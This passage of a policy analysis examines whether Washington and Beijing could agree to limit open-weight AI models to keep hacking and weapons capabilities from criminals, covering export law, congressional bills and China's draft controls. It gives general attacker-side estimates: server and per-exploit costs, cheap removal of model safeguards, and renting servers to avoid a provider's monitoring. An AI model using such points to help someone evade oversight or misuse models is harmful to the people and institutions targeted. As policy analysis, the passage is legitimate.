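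The South Korean banks would not have benefited much from a lag of any length. Their websites had weaknesses that ordinary security testing looks for, and the banks could have fixed them years before Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 existed.

### The same models in defenders' hands

Open models also help people repair software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, of which it rated 1,097 as medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai had an interest in reporting a large number, and the flaws remain exploitable until someone repairs them. But the company also launched OpenVuln, a service that lets other developers scan their own code with the model.

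Many defenders could do this with closed models, as the Glasswing partners did. The main advantages of open models are that they are cheaper, more private and less likely to refuse. On tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved reliably in the British institute's tests, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents for tasks on which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3 to be a boon for defenders because of its low price, which is also available to attackers.

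Privacy could matter a lot in South Korea, where banks must keep their internal networks separate from the internet. Regulators are considering relaxing this requirement so that banks can use more AI in their defences, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. A bank could run an open model inside its separated network without any change to the rules.

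Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how well the software is maintained. A well-funded company can scan a program with GLM-5.3 before each release and remove flaws that an attacker with the same model would have found. Nobody does this for an abandoned program or a website that a bank has forgotten, and attackers can scan those too. A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on improving security. The figures on the lag support the call for better security more than the claim that the battle is unwinnable, since even a few months' delay can protect a lot of machines if their owners use the time.

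### The computing power an attacker needs

GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer, but a criminal gang could easily afford to rent a server that can run it. The model has about 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte each, the weights take up 700 gigabytes and would fit on a single server with eight large data-centre processors. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor, the server would cost about $580 a day, far less than the $10,000 a day that Lambert guessed for a model the size of Mythos. Z.ai has also published a smaller version with 320 billion weights, which would need about half as many processors.

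Most attackers don't need a server, because they can pay per request. One full attempt at the British institute's 32-step attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 needed about eight attempts for each working exploit. If each attempt cost $46, as in the GLM-5.2 estimate, an exploit would cost a little under $400. The true figure could be quite different, because the tasks were not the same and the model probably failed repeatedly on the harder flaws. Still, computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone who expects to make money from an attack.

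A company that runs an open-weight model and charges by the request can see what its customers ask for and close their accounts, as a closed developer can. The South Korean attacker seems to have accepted that risk, and the reseller apparently didn't intervene. A more cautious attacker could rent a server and run the model there, and the server's owner would see little more than heavy processor use.

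## Whether Washington would accept a limit on open weights

Attackers who run a model on a rented server are hard to monitor, so a limit would have to keep the weights off the internet. The American government has never imposed such a limit. Since 2025 it has encouraged developers to publish weights, no law clearly lets it stop them, and most of its measures on open models in 2026 concern Chinese ones. It could probably accept a narrow limit, such as a delay for models that fail a test, if Beijing accepted the same. A permanent ban on strong open models would conflict with its industrial policy.

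### From monitoring to encouragement

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested. The report compared open models with closed ones and with older tools, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency therefore recommended that the government impose no immediate restrictions but keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

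The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more favorable to open models, arguing that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan also told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks but did not make publication depend on the results.

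The geostrategic argument favours publishing strong models in particular. A company in Jakarta or São Paulo choosing between free models will usually take the better one, so an American model held well below the frontier would win few users from a stronger Chinese one. The argument therefore weighs more heavily against a limit on American models alone than against one that also bound China.

### What American developers publish

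American companies publish weights for different reasons, and a limit would affect them unequally. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones, such as gpt-oss and Google's Gemma series. Nvidia publishes models partly because people who run them need chips. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, both much younger, have made open weights central to their business. Meta sells access to its Muse models and decides case by case which to publish. Anthropic has released no open weights, according to Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt.

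A ceiling near the frontier would do little to hurt OpenAI and Google at present, and might even protect their paid services from free competitors, but it would badly hurt Reflection AI if that company caught up with them.

According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), 25 companies signed an open letter on open weights in July 2026, when Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence drew attention. Anthropic did not sign but said it also opposed a ban. Masnick, a critic, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

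The signatories warned that "premature restrictions" would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow (2026), *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reports that they opposed broad restrictions, which leaves some room for a narrow one. But the lobbying has continued, and in early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

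### Why export law stops at publication

The obvious legal tool is export control. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. But the regulations generally don't apply to unclassified technology that somebody has made public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. This exemption lets scientists publish papers without asking the Commerce Department first. It also means that a company may need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

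The Biden administration kept the exemption for published weights when it wrote the first controls on model weights. Its diffusion rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to most countries. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

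The government can act much faster on closed models than on open-weight ones. When a June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, Anthropic could comply within days because every user depended on its servers.

That order also divided people by nationality, whereas the rule Bessent described would divide them by whether they act for a state. Controls based on nationality would miss American criminals and restrict foreign government laboratories, which are state actors. Export control is therefore poorly suited to deciding who may use a closed model. It would suit open weights better, but only because nobody can publish a file to Americans alone, so requiring a licence for foreigners would amount to a ban on publication.

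The Commerce Department could try to restrict open weights by narrowing the export-control exemption for published material. It has a precedent in encryption software, some of which remains controlled after publication unless its source code is also public. The president's emergency economic powers look less promising because Congress has barred presidents from using them to regulate "informational materials", and a company that wanted to publish weights would argue that they qualify.

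### What a court might make of a limit

Any of these measures would face a free-speech objection, because the US Constitution's First Amendment protects publishing. The closest cases come from the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

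Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody reads a hundred billion numbers, most of which were set by an automatic process. In 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech, but allowed the restriction because it was aimed at what the program did. The government could use the same argument to defend a limit on weights that can be used to build cyberattacks. Researchers who study weights to understand how models work would have a stronger speech claim than a company that only wants customers.

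If a court treated the limit in this way, the government would still have to show that the harm was real and that the limit didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The government could cite several independent tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but in biology the other side would cite the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. A ban on all models above a certain size would be difficult to justify on this evidence. Delaying the release of a model that had failed a particular test would be easier to justify, especially if officials had to decide quickly and the developer could appeal.

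### Testing that is voluntary on paper

The administration has taken some steps towards controlling releases without settling these questions. In June 2026 it issued Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary testing of new frontier models. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article, was calling the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in its full title. Conner points out that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

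The White House has since asked for more. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A system like this depends on how much a company needs the government's goodwill. Large developers want federal contracts, export permissions and help with power supplies, which gives them good reason to wait for approval. A start-up or university group that needs none of these could publish without waiting. The secrecy is a particular problem for them. The developer of a closed model can release it and adjust if officials object, but someone who publishes weights needs to know beforehand whether a review applies and what it takes to pass.

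### Chinese origin and criminal use

Much of the apparent American support for a limit on open weights is concern about China. One test is whether a worry would disappear if an American company had published the same weights.

In October 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek in civilian agencies. The ban can reduce the risk that officials come to depend on a Chinese supplier or use a model with hidden faults. Both worries would mostly disappear if the supplier were American. But the ban doesn't stop criminals from downloading DeepSeek's models in any country. Banning the use of Chinese models throughout the American economy wouldn't stop them either. It would restrict companies that obey the law, including those that use the models to defend themselves.

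The joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party combines both kinds of worry. The committees spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance attracted the companies.

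The committees' concerns here are about who made the models. They mainly compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress had warned against it. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They also worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that their developers copied American models.

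Their concern about cyberattacks is different because it would apply equally to an American model with the same weights. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. Yet the first of their five groups of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", because the United States lacks a competitive open model at the price and performance customers want. The others cover identifying which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing companies that copy American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. None of the headings includes a limit on what American developers may publish.

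An American alternative would reduce dependence on China but could make criminal misuse slightly worse. To win customers from GLM-5.3, it would have to write and repair software about as well, so it would probably be good at attacking software too. If the United States and China banned the release of any model that matched Mythos Preview at hacking, the ban would probably cover the model the committees want built. A delay of a few months before publication would be easier to reconcile with the committees' recommendation, since a business can wait that long for a cheaper model.

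### How the bills in Congress would treat open weights

Congress could settle the question of authority, and members have proposed several bills. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have formally established CAISI and required large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model. The draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that gives its model away might well earn less than that and be exempt.

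By December attention had moved to three stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | By refusing approval, which a developer needs before release |
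| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

None of these proposals singles out open weights for a ban. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would probably affect them most directly, because releasing an advanced model would need approval, and publishing its weights is a way of releasing it. SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them. The sponsors' announcement does not mention open weights (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

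SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The developer of a closed model can watch for such actions and shut the model down, but the developer of an open model might be liable for a copy that someone else had altered and left running, unless the final text made an exception. Few insurers would cover that risk, so liability alone could discourage developers from publishing weights.

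#### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most specific about weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes releasing it openly. The bill's examples of a "substantial modification" include publishing the weights of a model after first selling access to it, as Meta plans to do with Muse Spark 1.2. The developer would have to publish a new report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the weights.

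The bill is less clear about marginal uplift. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons "that is not publicly available", so a developer might argue that a rival's open model already gives the same help. But a separate exclusion covers only information that people can find from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook, so a rival's model would not count. Regulators who followed the exclusion would avoid letting many small increases in help add up, while those who followed the first phrase could let each developer justify its model by pointing to the one released before it.

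The bill may also miss many open models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each weight in use, multiplied by the number of tokens of training text. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers have since trained larger models, but more efficient training keeps reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The July text lets regulators raise the threshold but not lower it. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals would need to rely on direct measurements of those abilities.

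For models it does cover, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend release if the risk were imminent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Back to back, the two orders would hold back a model for about four and a half months, close to the lower estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could go to court, which should make the power easier to defend if it is challenged as a restriction on speech. But the risk must be "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that made bank breaches somewhat easier might not qualify.

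Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill with Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Hashim and colleagues call that version the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### What Washington could deliver

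If Trump promised Xi a limit when they meet in Miami in December, he would have to rely on American companies to follow it. They probably would for a while, because the companies with the strongest models already keep them closed for commercial reasons. Relying on them would become harder once an American developer of open models caught up, which is the aim of the Action Plan and the House committees. The government could then press the company to wait, or narrow the export exemption and defend the change in court, where it might lose.

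The misuse reading would require less change to American law, since the government can already prosecute offenders and help companies repair their software. Under the capability reading, Washington would need a statute to make a dependable promise. Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats then take control, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a new bill would normally still need the signature of a president who has warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

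Even if SAFE AI passed quickly, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once, but for an open-weight model the Commerce Secretary would have to use them before the developer published the weights.

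## Whether Beijing would accept a limit on open weights

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to limiting open weights than Washington does. It can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights through regulation or simply by telling it not to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, since they let the companies publish all three. Beijing would probably refuse a general ceiling on open models for now, because it gains a good deal from them. It might accept a narrow ban on publishing models with specified hacking or weapons abilities. Export controls it drafted in October 2026 mention non-state actors but would do little to stop those actors from getting published models.

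### Why the government encourages publication

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees with observers who took this as an unconditional endorsement. Webster points out that Xi next said countries should "ensure security and controllability", and ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Chinese policy regularly pairs the two aims, and a key regulation on generative AI requires the state to give them equal emphasis. The speech therefore supports open models but leaves Xi free to restrict them.

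Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of computing power. According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested $350 billion or more in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion. Publishing the weights lets developers elsewhere improve a Chinese model at their own expense. It also lets customers run the model on their own machines, which frees more of the developer's scarce processors to train the next one.

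Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. When a developer publishes a model's weights, engineers at a company such as Huawei can adapt their own chips and software to it. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, though he also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

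The government wants independence from suppliers too. A ministry or bank that uses a foreign closed model has to send its data abroad and can lose access, as Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 in June. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in China, but its owner could still end the service. A ministry that has the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified documents. Gu Lingyun of Peking University has described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

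Developers could help chipmakers and ministries by giving them unpublished weights under contract. China would find it harder to gain influence abroad that way. At the July conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. The Jamestown Foundation compares it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, but with access to models rather than loans as the main benefit.

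Chinese policy had been moving in this direction for years. A 2023 initiative on AI governance called for assistance to developing countries, and the State Council's "AI+" plan of 2025 promised to help them strengthen their AI capabilities. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, is franker about what China gets in return, arguing that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

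Zhang may be too confident about this. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but a government that has downloaded the weights owes China nothing and can ignore its rules. Many of the organisation's members could also manage with models well below the frontier, so a limit on only the strongest models would reduce China's influence less than a general ban would. It would still damage China's reputation for sharing its best models while American companies keep theirs closed.

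Developers also have a commercial reason to release open weights, because foreign customers are wary of Chinese services. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model). Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but changed its mind after the open release of R1 made DeepSeek famous.

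### What Chinese companies keep closed

Chinese companies are split on open weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, while ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to publish its strongest models. It published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical staff wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about revenue from the service. Later that year it held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, since Alibaba is a large cloud provider with enough computers to serve customers itself and other services to sell them. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing its "Max" models, and followed Moonshot in seeking a share of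 the revenue from other companies that host them.

A limit would therefore hurt Moonshot and Z.ai much more than ByteDance, which would lose nothing and might gain some of their customers. If Beijing proposed one, the industry would not be united against it. Beijing might also get part of the same effect without imposing a limit, if more companies decided their best models were too valuable to give away.

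### Chinese proposals for limits

Chinese scholars have also proposed limits. At a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file details with a regulator. Strategically important frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group.

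Huang Li, whose research a major state fund supports, would instead draw up a negative list of models that nobody may publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is the closest Chinese counterpart to the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it fits the capability reading of the rule. The part about vulnerabilities is probably too broad, since almost any strong programming model can find some, including the one Z.ai offers developers for checking their code.

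Chen's tiers depend largely on a technology's importance to the state, while Huang's list depends on the harm a model could do. Huang's test is better for keeping dangerous abilities from criminals, because a small, cheap model that is good at hacking may have little strategic value, and an important model need not be dangerous.

Some people in the industry see little need for either. A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation in July that publishing the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone has the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has that power, but it already has stronger models.

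That is a poor answer to fears about crime, though it may be a fair answer to fears about foreign armies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China, about four times as many as GLM-5.3. Renting enough servers to run it would therefore cost roughly $2,300 a day on the assumptions used earlier. A criminal gang could afford that for as long as an attack takes, or use a smaller model.

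#### What might change officials' minds

Webster doubts that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents start using them, though foreign observers often expect it to. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to go through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, whichever model they use.

He thinks a serious cyberattack is more likely to change the government's mind, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for it. On 17 August, he asked whether officials would really let a model as capable as Mythos spread to criminals. Less than two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected late in training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Officials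 evidently didn't stop the release, though they may not have known how well the model would do in outside tests.

A demonstration that a model could help design a new pathogen might also alarm Chinese officials. They could respond by requiring developers to filter training data rather than ban the release of weights. They may feel they have time, because Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year and American companies will probably encounter new dangers first. That reasoning holds only while the lag lasts and American companies report what they find.

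China has no general AI law. The legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The commerce ministry has moved faster, using its existing power over exports.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

The ministry began private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in about June. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, perhaps including open-weight ones, and considered making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's AI technology, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes the purpose as keeping the West from acquiring advanced technology and leading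 start-ups.

Officials had in mind the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) argues that this case did much to bring about the new controls.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would require companies to get a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

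The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the ban on malicious-code technology by saying that the technology could endanger national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. This wording is much closer to Bessent's in May than anything in China's accounts of the summits is. The spokesperson also said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. A negotiator looking for common ground could reasonably start with these statements.

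The draft would restrict a general-purpose model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Separate entries would restrict models of any size trained on data that the state classes as "important" and prohibit those trained on "core" data.

These criteria measure how advanced or sensitive a model is, not how much it would help a criminal. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking when CAISI tested it, has about a third of the weights needed to meet the size threshold. It could still qualify by its ranking, but a model in the top ten this year may drop out next year without becoming any less dangerous.

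#### Models that are not yet public

The draft would let developers keep publishing. It excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. The spokesperson said that in most cases approval would come as soon as a company applied.

A restricted model that nobody has published is therefore covered, but the treatment depends on what its developer does with it:

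| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps distributing weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes a new restricted model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or API | Not an export of the model |
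| Gives the weights only to users in China | Not an export |

荣 applies the criteria to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights, but only ERNIE 5.0 would be affected in practice, because the others' weights are already public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion, and would qualify by its ranking, but its weights are also public.

The result is odd for a policy partly meant to prevent misuse. A company could need an ordinary licence to install a closed model for one foreign bank whose identity it had checked, but it would get a licence automatically if it gave the same model to everyone in the world.

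The prohibited technologies might be an exception, since a company can't get a licence to export them. An unpublished tool built specifically to write malicious code should fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can also write such code. Officials could block the release of almost any strong programming model if they interpreted the ban broadly, but that would contradict their promises about open source. A narrow interpretation would let criminals go on downloading general models that can write the same code.

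#### What is in force now

The public could comment on the list until 15 November, and the ministries had issued no final version by early December. Only a temporary registration rule is in force. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

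The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination and the intended use. A company that posts weights online can't know any of these, so officials learn from the form that a release is coming but not who will get the model.

Registration has not held up open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and then completed their open releases within a week of the announcement, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). The article is republished from Yuyuan Tantian, one of the state broadcaster's commentary accounts. It was meant to reassure the industry, but it fits the ministry's promise of quick approval.

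The same Yuyuan Tantian article argues for openness on the grounds that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so government departments and research institutes can do it even if they could never build a frontier model. That also means officials could choose to test a model between registration and release, which would give the ministry something close to conditional release without a new law. The draft does not require such a test.

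### A model that stays in China

Even much stricter export controls would not satisfy the strict or the capability reading. The ministry counts a transfer as an export only if it moves restricted technology out of China, so non-state actors inside China could still obtain the model.

If Beijing let a developer distribute a powerful model's weights only to registered Chinese users, chipmakers could still adapt their products to the model and banks could still run it offline. Beijing would therefore keep two of the benefits it now gets from open weights. But the users would include private companies and individuals, some of whom might be criminals. CrowdStrike thinks the person who broke into the South Korean banks may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong. If so, an export ban would have denied Chinese models to the investigators in Seoul but not to the attacker.

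Registration might deter some people, because the police would know who had downloaded the model. But one user could copy the file and send it abroad, and foreign criminals would then have it too. Beijing may worry less about criminals at home because it monitors its own internet closely. That monitoring can catch someone who posts a fraudulent message, but it is less useful against someone who runs a model on a private machine to attack a bank in another country.

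To keep a model from non-state actors everywhere, the government would have to stop its developer from publishing the weights. Huang's negative list would prohibit publication for models with specified dangerous abilities. Chen's top tier would prohibit it for core technology, except where officials allowed limited sharing. Both are still scholars' proposals. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the tiers reported in July came from a single unofficial proposal at a legal roundtable.

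If Washington asked for a limit, Beijing could most easily agree to ban the publication of tools built to produce malicious code, since it already plans to ban their export. It would have to extend the export ban to distribution within China, but few legitimate companies would object. A ban on models that give expert help with biological weapons also seems possible, because China would lose little as long as most models stayed below the threshold. The draft's biomedical section already prohibits exports of some pathogen technologies on the ground that they affect the health of all humanity.

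Beijing would find a short delay before publishing the strongest models harder to accept, but it could agree to one. Companies already have to register, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. Beijing would want American developers to face the same delay, and would probably insist on doing the testing itself. A permanent ceiling on all strong open models would take away the foreign users and influence that China gains by publishing, while leaving America's closed services unaffected. Beijing has little reason to accept such a ceiling unless an attack or an accident persuades it that the models threaten China more than they help it.

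## Whether a limit could be verified and enforced

If Washington and Beijing agreed on even a short delay, each would want to know that the other was keeping to it. Public releases are easy to see and test, but leaks, theft and copying are much harder to trace. Neither government controls what a third country publishes. Both already belong to an arrangement for keeping dangerous technology from non-state actors, though it covers weapons rather than software.

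### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers. The same person can therefore be a non-state actor in one activity and not in another. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer at a licensed company would have lawful authority to train a model at work, but would become a non-state actor by copying its weights to a private drive.

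States may not help non-state actors to get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, possess or use them. They must also control the related materials, and those duties show how differently closed and published weights would fare:

| Duty under Resolution 1540 | Closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account for and secure the items | The developer can log and guard each copy | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
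| Protect them physically | Guards and locked data centres | No single place to protect |
| Police the borders | Officials can investigate smuggling and theft | Anyone can download the file from abroad |
| Control exports and end users | The developer can check its customers | The developer doesn't know who the users are |

Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member but does not set up inspections. It created a committee and called on governments to report to it within six months on what they had done. A government could report a good law that it did not enforce. Some governments also lacked the staff or expertise to comply. The Council anticipated this and invited richer states to help. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* examines how coordination, capacity building and risk assessments have helped states carry out their duties.

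The resolution might already cover a few AI models. Its controls extend to technology that could help someone develop these weapons, if a treaty or a national control list includes it. A government that listed models with expert virology skills could argue that it had a duty to secure them. Hacking models would fall outside the resolution, and no state has to list any model.

The United States and China could start a new resolution the way this one began. The American draft circulated among the Council's five permanent members for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

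### Zheng Lefeng's three pillars

Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the collection Brookings published in January 2026, thinks nuclear non-proliferation depends on three things. Strict controls on critical materials and technology make a bomb hard to build. Export controls, security conventions and national obligations make governments responsible for the institutions, companies and people under their jurisdiction. The major powers also agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable, which makes it hard for terrorists to operate.

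Zheng does not think this system can be applied directly to AI, because AI is cheap to start using, has civilian and military uses, and is sold almost everywhere. Models, data and computing power are spread across civilian companies, often beyond effective state oversight. Inspectors can count uranium because each kilogram is in one place, but copying a file leaves the original where it was. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that helps inspectors, and that a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention has proved elusive. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that convention as a precedent for their red line, but it is a precedent only for agreeing on a ban and does not show how to check compliance.

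Zheng's objection is very strong once weights are public. Before publication, making governments responsible for companies in their jurisdiction could still work, because few companies can train a frontier model. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong open-weight systems. Beijing can supervise seven companies, or even twenty, far more easily than it could supervise everyone who downloads their models.

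Zheng would aim to keep non-state actors from the most dangerous AI capabilities rather than from AI in general, which is close to the capability reading. Zheng also calls US-China cooperation necessary but far from sufficient, because attackers can turn to whichever country regulates least.

### What outsiders can check

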